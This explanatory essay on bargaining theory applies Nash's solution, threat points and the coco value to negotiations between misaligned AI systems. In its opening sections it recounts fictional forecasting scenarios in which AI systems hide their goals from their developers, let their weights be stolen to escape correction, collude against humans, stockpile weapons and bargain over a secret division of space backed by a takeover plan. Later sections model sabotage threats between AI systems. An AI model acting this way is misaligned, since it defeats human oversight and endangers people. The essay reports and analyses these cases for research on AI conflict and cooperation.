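# Disagreement points and threats in bargaining between misaligned AI systems

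## How the outcome of failed talks shapes a deal

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory about parties who could all gain from an agreement but prefer different agreements. For example, a seller might accept any price above 200, and a buyer might pay up to 300. Both gain from a sale at a price in between, but they still have to agree on one. The price they settle on depends a good deal on what each can do after walking away. The disagreement point, or fallback, is the pair of payoffs the two parties receive if they reach no agreement.

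The theory also applies to AI systems that negotiate. Companies increasingly use AI agents as go-betweens in supply-chain contracts, the allocation of radio spectrum and legal disputes, according to *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026). A more worrying case involves two highly capable systems that are both misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. Their goals also differ from each other, and neither cares what the other wants, but they may still have good reason to trade.

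### Why misaligned systems might make a deal

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes such a deal in detail. Agent-4, an American company's model, has developed long-term goals that conflict with those of its makers. It expects them to find out, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. At the Chinese company DeepCent, the copy meets Deep-1, a weaker model that is misaligned in its own way. The two join forces in something like a corporate merger, with hundreds of thousands of instances of both working throughout the company.

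Agent-4 and Deep-1 merge because each expects to end up powerless on its own, since the United States has far more compute (the processing power that AI runs on). In a reply to readers, the scenario's author at the AI Futures Project explained that what each system could do without a deal also shapes the deal's terms. Agent-4 can escape to other servers if Deep-1 turns it away, so it can insist on full cooperation or none. DeepCent's staff trust Deep-1, which could probably get them to shut Agent-4 down.

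Two months later, Agent-4 and Deep-2, the upgraded Deep-1, bargain with Elara-3, an American model that shares its developers' goals. Agent-4 and Deep-2 have built up conventional and biological weapons, but they put their chance of taking over the world at only about 10%. They offer a settlement in which Elara-3 keeps Earth and the three systems divide up space. Deep-2 gets half of space, and Agent-4 and Elara-3 get a quarter each, with Elara-3 holding its share for the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more compute and the backing of a stronger state. The systems then design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce both a public arms-control treaty and their secret division of space. If the deal collapses, Agent-4 and Deep-2 return to their takeover plan.

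In *AI-2027 Response*, Gatlen doubts that systems of unequal strength would make deals like this. He is responding to the group's earlier scenario, AI 2027, in which an American system called Agent-5 and its weaker Chinese rival, DeepCent-2, agree to support each other against the humans and later replace themselves with a jointly designed successor. Gatlen's objections are mostly about carrying out the contract. The weaker system cannot easily check that the stronger one is designing the successor honestly, blending two sets of values into one may take longer than the systems have, and neither system can be sure that the other will go through with its own deletion.

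These are problems of commitment, which means binding an agent to a later action even if it would then prefer not to take it. AI 2027 offers a partial answer: replace both systems gradually. If one side cheats when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own machines that already run the treaty's AI, along with everything its rival has. That discourages cheating, but does little for a weaker party that cannot tell whether the treaty's AI is what it seems to be. Gatlen concedes that a weaker system could still have an incentive to offer, because it could do a stronger one great harm, for instance by getting China to bomb American data centres. He puts about 70% on DeepCent's system having enough leverage that a contract would beat competing if negotiation took no time or resources. The objection therefore applies mainly to verification and enforcement, since unequal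 power by itself mostly changes the terms of a deal.

### The parts of a bargaining problem

Working out those terms starts with payoffs, the numbers that measure how much each party values an outcome. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gives an example with two agents who have different goals. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend units on either goal. Alice's payoff is the total number of units spent on her goal. Bob's goal has diminishing returns, and an agent who spends *r* units on it adds √(2*r*) to Bob's payoff. If each spends only on their own goal, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, about 3.16. If Alice instead spends one unit on Bob's goal and Bob spends two on hers, Alice gets 11 and Bob gets √2 + √6, about 3.86, so both are better off without either making a threat.

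The feasible set contains every pair of payoffs that Alice and Bob could reach by agreement. Its outer edge, the Pareto frontier, contains the outcomes where neither party can do better without making the other worse off. If Alice and Bob bargain well, they should end up somewhere on the frontier, but they rank its points in opposite orders.

The disagreement point narrows the range of possible deals. Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that an agreement needs both parties, whereas either can cause disagreement alone. So neither will accept less than it would get if talks failed.

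One candidate for the fallback is a Nash equilibrium, a set of actions from which no party gains by changing only its own action. In Alice and Bob's case, each would spend everything on their own goal. A more pessimistic candidate is the maximin payoff, the most a party can guarantee itself whatever the other does. A Nash equilibrium never gives a party less than its maximin, because the maximin allows for an opponent that would harm the party even if doing so also harmed itself. A party might also choose its fallback action as a threat, a possibility Nash later modeled. For AI agents that learn by trial and error, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats the disagreement point as the return each agent gets if cooperation fails. Designers usually leave this number implicit, according to the paper, but an agent has a fallback either way.

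### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for picking one point on the frontier. Write *x* and *y* for the payoffs that A and B get from an agreement, and *a* and *b* for their fallback payoffs. The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible agreement, with *x* at least *a* and *y* at least *b*, that maximises

(*x* − *a*) × (*y* − *b*)

which is the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point.

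Nash proved that only the product rule meets all four conditions he thought a reasonable rule should meet, which Kıbrıs sets out. First, the agreement should lie on the Pareto frontier. Second, if the problem looks the same from both sides, the two parties should get the same. Third, rescaling one party's payoffs, as when a price moves from pounds to pence, should not change the real outcome. Fourth, if the parties would choose some agreement from a large set, they should still choose it after losing options they had passed over. People have argued about the last condition since Nash proposed it, and rival rules drop it.

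The rule gets simpler with transferable utility, the assumption that payoffs can pass between the parties one for one, as with money. One total then describes everything a group can divide, as Ohio State University's *Cooperative Game Theory* explains. Call it *T*, so that *x* + *y* = *T*. The gains *x* − *a* and *y* − *b* now always add up to *T* − *a* − *b*, the surplus that the agreement creates. Two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal, so each party gets its fallback plus half the surplus:

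*x* = *a* + (*T* − *a* − *b*)/2 = *T*/2 + (*a* − *b*)/2

*y* = *b* + (*T* − *a* − *b*)/2 = *T*/2 + (*b* − *a*)/2

In words, each side receives half the total, plus half the difference between its own fallback payoff and the other's. Only the difference matters.

### Two systems and 100 units of compute

Suppose systems A and B can share 100 units of compute if they agree. Without an agreement, A has 30 units, B has 20, and the other 50 go to waste. The agreement therefore creates a surplus of 50. Each system gets its fallback plus half the surplus, so A ends up with 55 and B with 45.

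Now make failure more harmful while leaving the 100 units alone. The harm occurs only if talks break down.

| If talks fail | A's fallback | B's fallback | Surplus | Deal (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra harm | 30 | 20 | 50 | 55, 45 |
| Each loses 10 | 20 | 10 | 70 | 55, 45 |
| Only B loses 20 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 65, 35 |
| A loses 10, B loses 20 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 60, 40 |

When both fallbacks fall by 10, the deal does not change. Each side has 10 more to lose from a breakdown, but the gap between the fallbacks is still 10. Lowering only B's fallback shifts the deal in A's favor by half the reduction, so a drop of 20 for B gains A 10. In the last row, A's fallback is worse than it was at the start, but A still gets a better deal because B's fallback has fallen further. An agent that expects to reach agreement can gain from a course of action that would hurt it if talks failed, as long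 as it would hurt the other side more.

Equal harm to both fallbacks is neutral only if the two systems measure their losses in the same unit and split the surplus evenly. Compute provides a common unit here, but two unrelated goals generally do not. Kıbrıs describes a weighted version of Nash's rule for parties with different bargaining power, and with transferable utility the weights are shares of the surplus. If A gets 60% of the surplus, the original deal becomes 60 to 40. If each fallback then drops by 10, A gets 20 plus 60% of 70, which is 62, so the equal harm favours the stronger bargainer.

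*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models bargaining between humans and an AI, and separates the outcome of failed talks from bargaining power. The more a conflict would harm humans, the less they get if talks fail. The AI's bargaining power separately shifts the division towards the AI. Growing AI capability also creates a commitment problem, because unless the parties can bind themselves now, their next bargain will reflect the AI's greater power.

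### What unequal power does to the terms

Gatlen's example shows that a deal can benefit both systems even when one is much more likely to win a fight. Gatlen supposes that open competition would destroy both systems with 50% probability, leave Agent-5 in control with 40% and leave DeepCent's system in control with 10%. As an alternative to building a joint successor, Gatlen suggests a lottery that deletes one of the two. Agent-5 would survive 80% of the time and DeepCent's system 20%, which doubles the chances of both.

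The 80 to 20 lottery keeps the four-to-one ratio of the odds in a fight, but Nash's rule gives a different split. If control is worth 100 and any other outcome 0, fighting is worth 40 to Agent-5 and 10 to its rival. A deal has 100 to share, a surplus of 50, and Nash's rule adds half of that to each party's fallback, so Agent-5 should survive 65% of the time and its rival 35%. Both parties do better under either lottery than by fighting. The case for a deal would disappear only if fighting wasted nothing, for example because Agent-5 was certain to win.

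The later scenario departs from the simple formula in the other direction. If we treat Agent-4 and Deep-2 as one party with a 10% chance of winning everything, their fallback is 10. To get 75 of 100 units of space, they would need a fallback 50 units higher than Elara-3's, which puts Elara-3's at minus 40. Elara-3 would then have to regard war as much worse than getting no space. That is not absurd, since humanity could also lose Earth in a war, and the AI Futures Project cites Elara-3's aversion to death and destruction. It also cites Elara-3's risk aversion, which the transferable-utility formula leaves out.

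Risk aversion weakens a bargainer under Nash's rule. Kıbrıs illustrates this with a country negotiating over the tariff it may keep on European goods when it joins the European Union. Both sides get zero if talks fail. If the country's payoff rises in proportion to the tariff and the Union's falls in the same way, they settle on half the maximum tariff. But if the country's payoff is the square root of the tariff, it would rather have a modest tariff for certain than gamble on a high one. Failed talks still leave both sides with zero, but the country has more to fear from them, so the settlement drops to a third of the maximum.

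### Agents that reason alike

Very intelligent systems may not be able to work out the right division, but there is a respectable argument that they could work out that they should cooperate. Suppose two copies of one program play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Each copy can treat its own choice as evidence about the other's, and on some theories of rational choice that is reason enough to cooperate.

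This gives the copies a reason to cooperate, but it does not settle where on the Pareto frontier two agents with different goals should meet. Treutlein, who studies this kind of cooperation, concludes that a bargaining problem remains. To reach the frontier, all the cooperators have to maximise the same weighted sum of their payoffs, and choosing the weights reopens the original dispute. Putting everyone's payoffs on a common statistical scale and adding them up can leave some agents worse off than if they had never cooperated, even though the method looks neutral. Treutlein suggests that the Nash solution might serve as a focal point, an answer that agents settle on without talking because it stands out.

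The agents might settle on Nash's rule, but other rules stand out too. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule equalises the parties' gains as fractions of the most each could have gained. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* compares the two rules on a pie shared between an agent whose payoff is its share and a risk-averse agent whose payoff is the square root of its share. Nash's rule gives the first agent about 67% of the pie, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives it about 62%. If each agent holds out for the rule that favours it, the first demands 67% and the second demands 38%, which adds up to 105% of the pie. If neither gives way, both get the fallback.

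Neither agent has made a mistake in its reasoning. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) raises the same concern about real systems, which may be trained separately by different developers and have incompatible norms for dividing gains when they first meet. Torges (2021) argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that catastrophic bargaining failure remains a risk even if developers align each system, and that developers cannot safely leave the systems to solve the problem themselves.

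## Nash's model, in which each side chooses its threat

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both take the fallback as given, but parties can often change what happens if talks fail. In two examples from Houba and Bolt's survey of bargaining models, a union can announce a strike and a government can announce a trade war. A worse fallback for one side can mean a better deal for the other, so each party has a reason to consider how the deal would be affected when choosing what it would do after a breakdown.

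*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory of bargaining to let each side choose its threat. In this model, a threat is an action that a party commits to take if talks fail, chosen because it would harm the other side and so improve the party's own deal. The model gives threats full weight, so a party that could do a lot of harm with little harm to itself gets more, even if it never does any. There is a serious case for this, although it may sound like a licence for extortion. Self-interested parties who can make threats presumably will, so a theory that left threats out would predict the wrong deals.

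### Threats first, then demands

In *On the Nash Solution*, Sechiyama divides the game into four stages. Each party first chooses a threat, and then each tells the other what it has chosen. Next, each demands a payoff without knowing what the other will demand. If the two demands are compatible, both parties get what they demanded. Otherwise, both carry out their threats and receive the resulting payoffs.

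Each party makes only two decisions, first its threat and then its demand. When the parties choose their demands, they already know both threats and neither can take its threat back, so the fallback is as fixed as it was in Nash's 1950 problem. We can therefore work out the demands first, for any given pair of threats, and then which threats the parties would choose.

The demand stage has too many equilibria. The two systems from before have 100 units of compute to share, with fallbacks of 30 for A and 20 for B. If A demands 60 and B demands 40, neither can gain by changing its demand, because asking for more triggers the fallback and asking for less gives units away. The same is true of 70 and 30, and of any other pair of demands that adds up to 100 and gives each system at least its fallback.

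Nash solved this by blurring the line between compatible and incompatible demands. He assumed that demands totalling 100 or less always succeed, and that demands above 100 succeed with a probability that falls as the total rises. Asking for one more unit then slightly raises the risk of ending up with the fallback. A system minds that risk more when its gain over the fallback is larger, because that gain is what it would lose. If A's gain is larger than B's, A will want to lower its demand while B still wants to raise its own. Both are content with their demands only where the two gains are equal, which here means near 55 for A and 45 for B. As the blurring shrinks to nothing, the demands converge to exactly that division. Sechiyama shows that the same method selects the outcome with the largest product of gains when the parties cannot transfer payoffs one for one, so the 1950 rule is the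 demand game's only stable limit.

### Two systems that can hold or strike

Now let A and B choose what to do if talks fail. Each can hold, which leaves the other alone, or strike, for example by sabotaging the other's data centres. If A strikes, A loses 5 units and B loses 20. If B strikes, B loses 4 and A loses 20. If both strike, the losses add up, and B ends at minus 4, meaning it has lost all its compute and something else worth 4 units.

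| If talks fail | Fallback (A, B) | Surplus | Deal (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 30, 20 | 50 | 55, 45 |
| Only A strikes | 25, 0 | 75 | 62.5, 37.5 |
| Only B strikes | 10, 16 | 74 | 47, 53 |
| Both strike | 5, −4 | 99 | 54.5, 45.5 |

Committing to strike raises A's share whatever B does, from 55 to 62.5 if B holds and from 47 to 54.5 if B strikes. It also raises B's share, from 45 to 53 if A holds and from 37.5 to 45.5 if A strikes. So both commit to strike. The resulting fallback payoffs, 5 for A and minus 4 for B, are the threat point, meaning the disagreement point when each party picks its fallback action to get the best deal, given the other's choice.

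Since only the gap between the fallbacks matters here, a threat gains the side making it half the difference between the harm it would do to the other side and the harm it would do to its maker. A's strike gains A (20 − 5)/2, or 7.5 units, and B's gains B (20 − 4)/2, or 8.

All this threatening has hardly changed the deal. Compared with a world where nobody can strike, A has lost half a unit and B has gained it. The fallback, though, has gone from 50 units in total to 1. If everything goes as the model predicts, the two systems agree and nobody strikes. If talks fail by mistake, they lose nearly everything they could have shared. Both might well prefer a world without strikes for that reason alone, but neither can afford to give up its own threat while the other keeps one. A would fall to 47 and B to 37.5. (The model also ignores what it costs to acquire the means to strike in the first place.)

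Sechiyama's example, a pair of mineral-spring owners, has the same structure. The price of their water is 10 minus twice their total output, and production is free. If each owner maximises profit given what the other produces, each earns about 5.56. By cooperating, they could earn 12.5 together. Each owner's best threat is to produce 2.5 units, and if both do so, the price falls to zero. With or without the threats, they split the 12.5 evenly and get 6.25 each. The threats only reduce what each owner earns if bargaining breaks down, from about 5.56 to zero.

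### Why there is only one outcome

The hold-or-strike game is easy to solve because each side has one action that is better whatever the other does. Most games are not like that, and it isn't obvious that two parties adjusting their threats to each other would ever reach threats that neither wants to change.

Sechiyama's proof that two threats can be best replies to each other starts by allowing threats that involve chance, such as a commitment to strike with 30% probability. If B has two equally good best replies to A's threat, any random mixture of them is just as good. If A changes its threat slightly, B's old best replies remain nearly as good as its new ones. The same holds for A's replies to B. These properties meet the conditions of a theorem by the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani, which guarantees at least one pair of threats that are best replies to each other.

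The outcome is unique because the two parties' interests in the threat stage are directly opposed. Abreu and Pearce (2007) point out in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* that the deal always lies on the Pareto frontier, so any change of threats that gets A a better deal gets B a worse one. Suppose one stable pair of threats gave A 60 and another gave A 50. If A used its threat from the first pair and B used its threat from the second, A could get no more than 50, because otherwise A would have gained by switching threats in the second pair. But A would also have to get at least 60, because otherwise B would have gained by switching threats in the first pair. These can't both be true, so although there may be several stable pairs, they must all lead to the same deal.

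This argument works only for two parties. With three, a threat that helps one party may hurt another and have no effect on the third. Treutlein expects that a threat point would still exist in that case but might not be unique.

### Two axioms that give the same answer

Nash had already set out the theory for the RAND Corporation, in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), and there too the solution has two derivations. One is the model of negotiation. The other starts from properties that a solution ought to have and shows that only one solution has them all. Treutlein states the two axioms that Nash added in 1953 to deal with threats:

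- Taking away some of a party's options cannot improve the outcome for that party.
- There is some way of restricting both parties to a single strategy each without improving the outcome for A, and some way of doing so without improving it for B.

These axioms are enough to determine the deal in the hold-or-strike game. Suppose A loses its option to hold. By the first axiom, A cannot be better off as a result. By the second, we can then restrict each system to one strategy without making A better off. A's strategy must be to strike, while B's could be either. With one strategy each, the fallback is fixed, so Nash's original rule applies, and it gives A at least 54.5 whichever strategy B has. A must therefore get at least 54.5 in the full game. By the same argument, B gets at least 45.5 without its option to hold, so it must get at least that much in the full game. The two minimums add up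 to 100, the total available, so A must get exactly 54.5 and B exactly 45.5.

The axiom about losing options is the contentious one. A strike is an option, so the axiom implies that having the means to harm someone can never make a party worse off. No such rule holds in games without binding agreements, where an extra option often hurts the player who has it. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, defend a similar condition by imagining an arbitrator, who should at least not punish people for revealing what they can do. This argument is persuasive when the new option is a better way to produce something, but much less so when it is sabotage. Bargaining rules that give threats no weight violate the axiom.

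### A deal that is worse than no talks

A and B both do far better with a deal than if each held and acted alone. Nash's model does not guarantee this. Treutlein gives an example in which one player picks a row and the other picks a column. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| Row 2 | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

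Columns 1 and 2 alone form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gets 3 if they don't cooperate. With that Nash equilibrium as the fallback, Nash's rule gives each player 4.

Column 3 serves only as a threat. If the row player is on row 2, moving from column 2 to column 3 lowers the column player's payoff by 1 and the row player's by 6. The row player has no effective response, because switching to row 1 would lower its own payoff by another 1 and leave the column player's at 2. The threat point is therefore −3 for the row player and 2 for the column player.

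To find the new deal, look at the stretch of the Pareto frontier between (4, 4) and (2, 5). Every unit that the column player gains there costs the row player 2, so if *x* is the row player's payoff and *y* the column player's, *x* + 2*y* = 12. The product to maximise is

(*x* + 3) × (*y* − 2)

and it is largest at *x* = 2.5 and *y* = 4.75. The players can reach this with a lottery that gives them (2, 5) three times out of four and (4, 4) otherwise. Treutlein prints the solution as (5.5, 2.75), but these are the gains over the threat point, and adding the threat point back gives 2.5 and 4.75.

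The row player thus gets 2.5 from the deal, less than the 3 it would have had if the two had never bargained and each had done what was best for itself. It still accepts voluntarily, because it can no longer get a payoff of 3 once the column player has committed to column 3. The row player would do even worse if the two could transfer payoffs to each other. They would have a total of 8 to share and a gap of 5 between their fallback payoffs, so the row player would get 4 − 2.5 = 1.5.

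Sechiyama notes that under Nash's rule, the line from the fallback up to the deal is as steep as the frontier is at the deal, but slopes the other way. Every fallback on such a line leads to the same deal, so each party uses its threat to try to move the fallback to a line that ends at a better deal for itself. With transferable utility, the frontier falls by one unit for every unit across, so the lines are diagonals along which the difference between the two parties' fallback payoffs stays the same. In the example, the lines rise by only half a unit for every unit across. Lowering the row player's fallback by 6 therefore helps the column player as much as raising its own by 3, well above the 1 unit it loses by carrying out the threat.

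Treutlein also asks whether agents that cooperate because they reason alike could reach such a deal without talks or explicit threats. A consistent set of beliefs can support the deal. Suppose each player believes that if it departed from the deal, the other would turn out to be carrying out its threat. The row player can get at most −3 against column 3, and the column player can get at most 3 against row 2, so both prefer to stick to the deal. This does not show that such agents would hold these beliefs. Treutlein thinks threats should matter even less in this setting than in ordinary bargaining, and suggests that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion anyway.

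### The coco value

With transferable utility, there is a shorter route to the deal that Nash's model predicts. It splits the game into a game in which the two parties have identical interests and a game in which they have opposite ones. If an outcome pays A *x* and B *y*, then

(*x*, *y*) = ((*x* + *y*)/2, (*x* + *y*)/2) + ((*x* − *y*)/2, (*y* − *x*)/2)

The first part is a shared-interest game that pays both parties the average of their payoffs. The second is a zero-sum game, in which one party wins whatever the other loses. Kalai and Kalai value the shared-interest game at the most the parties can get in it, and the zero-sum game at its minimax value, which is the payoff each side can secure against an opponent trying to minimise it. Adding the two values gives the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value.

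For the two systems, the shared-interest part is half of 100, or 50 each. The zero-sum part depends on who strikes. These are A's payoffs in it, each of them half the difference between the fallbacks, and B's are the same numbers with the sign reversed:

| | B holds | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 5 | −3 |
| A strikes | 12.5 | 4.5 |

A wants a high number and B wants a low one. Striking is better for A in both columns and for B in both rows, so both strike and the number is 4.5. A gets 50 + 4.5 and B gets 50 − 4.5, the same 54.5 to 45.5 deal as before.

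The threat in this calculation need not be hostile. In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog vendors work in a beach town with 200 customers at the beach and 80 at the airport. Vendors who choose the same spot share its customers. One vendor makes $3 per customer and the other makes $1. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. Their combined earnings are highest, at $680, when the higher-margin vendor has the beach to itself and the other goes to the airport. The coco value is $440 and $240, so the higher-margin vendor keeps the beach and pays the other $160 for moving to the airport. The second vendor's threat is only to keep selling at the beach, as it would have done anyway.

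The formula also doesn't distinguish harming someone from declining to help. *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games* (Kalai and Kalai, 2010) describes a game in which one player can give up $1 so that the other receives $101. The coco value is $50 each, because the first player can do nothing. Most people would see that as a reasonable price for a favour. They would probably feel differently about a sabotage threat that earned the same amount, but the coco value depends only on the payoffs.

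Each side's ability to change the gap between the payoffs matters more than how symmetrical the game looks. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) describes a game with four outcomes, (2, 1), (−1, −2), (−2, −1) and (1, 2). Each player can guarantee itself exactly 0, and every outcome has a mirror image with the payoffs swapped. The row player gets 2 and the column player gets 1, although the symmetry suggests an even split of the best total, 3. This is because the row player chooses between the first two outcomes and the last two, and so decides alone who comes out ahead.

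Kalai and Kalai found that, when side payments are possible, the solutions Nash, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten had proposed for two-player games all give the coco value. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2013) adds John Harsanyi to the list and extends the finding to all the major bargaining and arbitration solutions in which the parties choose their threats.

Part of this convergence has a simple explanation. Nash and Raiffa both start from a pair of hypothetical threats and then move to the frontier. With side payments the frontier is a straight line, and on a straight line the usual rules for dividing gains all raise both payoffs by the same amount, so the choice of rule stops mattering under transferable utility. The convergence doesn't show that threats ought to count, since all of these solutions let them count from the start.

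The axioms are better evidence for the coco value. Kalai and Kalai prove that it is the only solution that meets five conditions. First, the parties get the largest possible total. Second, a party whose payoff is higher than the other's in every outcome also gets more in the deal. Third, adding a fixed sum to a party's payoffs adds the same sum to its share. Fourth, a new strategy that only mixes two existing ones doesn't change the deal. Fifth, gaining a new strategy never makes a party worse off. Threats enter through the fifth condition, so anyone who objects to them can reject that one.

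Kalai and Kalai acknowledge that the coco value requires binding agreements, side payments, and parties who value money in proportion to the amount. This last condition rules out the risk aversion that weakened the country in the tariff example. Two AI systems could use compute as their currency, but the formula would be exact only if each valued the last unit as much as the first. However, the coco value is unique, and a computer can find it quickly even for large games.

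### What a threat costs the party that makes it

An older approach, which goes back to John von Neumann, Oskar Morgenstern and Lloyd Shapley, measures each party's strength by its maximin payoff. A can guarantee itself 10 by holding, and B can guarantee itself 0. Each system gets half the total, plus or minus half the difference between these guarantees, so the split is 55 to 45. The guarantees don't depend on how much B loses by striking. If B lost 50 units instead of 4, A's guarantee would still be 10 and the deal would still be 55 to 45. In Nash's model, B would never choose such a threat, and A would get 62.5.

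Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, prefer the approach of Nash and Harsanyi for this reason. In one of their games, a player who would otherwise get 1, while the other gets 5, can wreck the arrangement and leave both with nothing. This threat leads to an even split of 3 each. If carrying it out would leave the threatening player with −1, that player's share drops to 2.5. They make the same point about two colluding firms with different production costs. Because each can threaten to flood the market, the older method gives them equal shares of the profit. But flooding the market hurts the high-cost firm more, so a method that counts this harm gives the low-cost firm the larger share.

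Kohlberg and Neyman also extend Nash's solution to any number of players. They define a group's threat power as the largest lead in total payoff over everyone else combined that the group can guarantee. Their new axiom, balanced threats, says that if every group has a threat power of zero, every player gets zero. They add four familiar axioms: the players share the largest available total, interchangeable players get the same amount, a player who affects nobody and receives nothing gets zero, and the value of two unrelated games played together is the sum of their separate values. Only one rule satisfies all five. It gives each player the average threat power of the groups of each size that include the player, averaged over all sizes. With two players, this is the coco value. With more, it can measure the power to block. A regulator who can approve or reject a large number of projects as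 a block gets about a quarter of what they are worth. Two regulators who must both approve get about 42% between them, but if either one's approval is enough, they get about a twelfth between them. The 2017 version adds a penalty for a regulator who blocks projects without good reason. If the expected penalty is half of the output lost, the regulator's position is worth a quarter of what it was without the penalty.

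The many-player case is less settled than the two-player case. In *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, Ray and Vohra (2024) treat what a group could do by itself as a limit that the deal must respect, not as a fallback to subtract from the payoffs. The difference matters because a group may prefer to leave. In a three-player example of Treutlein's, the Nash solution with the threat point as the fallback gives two players about 4.33 each and the third 5.67, but the first two could get 5 each by cooperating without the third.

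### Would anyone carry out the threat?

The model's weakest assumption is that a party will carry out its threat if bargaining fails. Suppose A and B have failed to agree. Carrying out its threat would now lose A 5 units and gain it nothing, because there is no longer a deal to influence. The same is true of B. If each can foresee that the other won't act, neither threat has any effect, so the fallback returns to 30 and 20, and the deal to 55 and 45. Nash avoids this problem by assuming that the parties have bound themselves to their threats in advance. Treutlein doubts that humans can credibly do so in many cases. There are partial remedies, but these already involve some loss. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions one, which is to carry out a small part of the threat to show that one is serious.

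Abreu and Pearce reply that parties may carry out their threats without binding themselves in advance, if they deal with each other over time and have a reputation to protect. In their model, the two sides act and receive payoffs in every period while they bargain, so a strike hurts as long as it lasts. At any moment they can sign an enforceable contract that settles everything from then on. If both are known to be rational, almost any efficient division can be an equilibrium. Abreu and Pearce then add a small probability that either side is immovable, meaning that it keeps making the same demand and taking the same action until it gets its way. A rational party can pretend to be immovable, but if it stops pretending, it reveals that it is rational and can then do no better than accept the other side's offer.

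The two sides then enter a war of attrition. In the strike example, with payoffs counted per period, A demands 54.5 and strikes while it waits, as it would in Nash's model. B demands 60 and also strikes. While they wait, A gets 5 per period and B gets −4. B would get 45.5 by giving in, so it loses 49.5 for each period it waits. A would get 40 by giving in, so it loses only 35. Either side would get 14.5 more per period by outlasting the other than by giving in.

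B will keep waiting only if A is likely enough to give in soon. Because B loses more by waiting than A does, this chance must be higher than the chance of B giving in that keeps A waiting. The more likely a rational A would have been to give in by now, the more immovable A looks if it hasn't, so A's reputation for being immovable grows faster than B's. The two reputations can stay in balance only if B gives in at the very start with high probability. By Abreu and Pearce's formula, B gives in at once about 87% of the time if each side initially looks to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being immovable, and about 98% of the time if that chance is one in a million.

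A's advantage depends on its strike. If A made the same demand but held while B struck, A would get 10 per period and B would get 16. B would then lose 29.5 by waiting and A would lose 30, giving B a narrow advantage. So A has a reason to keep striking in every period, even though striking hurts it and it never promised to strike. Abreu and Pearce prove that as the chance of immovable parties shrinks towards zero on both sides, each side's payoff approaches its payoff in Nash's threat model. The result holds even if the immovable parties follow complicated strategies that respond to the other side's actions. Abreu and Pearce's follow-up, *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (2015), argues that enforcing threats is far less of a problem here than in Nash's one-off game.

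This is a good answer to the objection, but it depends on what the parties can tell about each other. Abreu and Pearce assume that immovable parties truthfully announce at the start what kind they are. Wolitzky (2011), in *Indeterminacy of reputation effects in repeated games with contracts*, drops this assumption and adds a soft type that looks immovable but may give in later. Someone facing a stubborn party now has a reason to wait in case it turns out to be soft, so acting tough may not work. In Wolitzky's example, two players have a total of 2 to share. If the only committed players are truly immovable ones who insist on 1, the rational players get 1 each. But if a tenth of committed players are truly immovable and the rest are soft, a rational player could get anything between 0.1 and 1.9. Nash's threats are then one of many possible outcomes. Two AI systems from different developers,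 meeting for the first time, would probably be closer to Wolitzky's case than to Abreu and Pearce's, unless they could inspect each other well enough to tell a firm commitment from a soft one.

The reply also needs a threat that a party can carry out a little at a time. For example, a party can sabotage one data centre this week and another the next, and the other side can stop the sabotage at any point by agreeing. The takeover plan that Agent-4 and Deep-2 fall back on in the AI Futures Project's scenario doesn't work this way, because launching it ends the bargaining. There is then no later deal in which a reputation for carrying out threats could help.

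## Bargaining rules that give threats no weight

Some critics would object to Nash's model even if every threat were perfectly credible, because a rule that counts threats in full rewards anyone who invents a new one. Under the coco value, if A has an option that costs it nothing and that B would pay $1,000 to avoid, A gains $500 even if it never uses the option. Both sides therefore have a reason to look for ways to hurt each other.

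Critics of rewarding threats want a rule under which the ability to make a threat brings no advantage, so that nobody has a reason to acquire it. They are asking which rule agents should adopt to avoid giving each other bad incentives, which is a separate question from what hostile parties would do without a rule.

### Why an extra option can hurt

The critics drop Kalai and Kalai's condition that gaining a new strategy never makes a party worse off. The game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other, shows why. Each driver wants the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. If one car came without a steering wheel and the other driver knows it, the other driver will swerve. If that car is then fitted with a steering wheel, the other driver can reasonably ask that they take turns swerving, so the driver who gained the option to swerve ends up worse off.

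On this view, the argument from axioms goes wrong in the hold-or-strike game by starting with a version of A that can only strike. B pays this A because nobody can otherwise prevent the strike. Once A can also hold, B may well object to paying to avoid a strike that A would choose only in order to be paid.

Defenders of threats can answer that a driver in a game of chicken can always throw the steering wheel out of the window. If A can bind itself to strike, and B sees this before making any commitment of its own, the option to hold takes nothing away from A. The condition is therefore reasonable for a party that can always commit first. But two parties can't both commit first, and if both drivers throw out their steering wheels, they will crash.

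### A fallback that both sides would act on

One remedy is to give weight only to a fallback that each side would want to carry out if talks failed. A Nash equilibrium has this property by definition. The parties take an equilibrium as their fallback, agree on the outcome with the largest total payoff, and split the surplus evenly.

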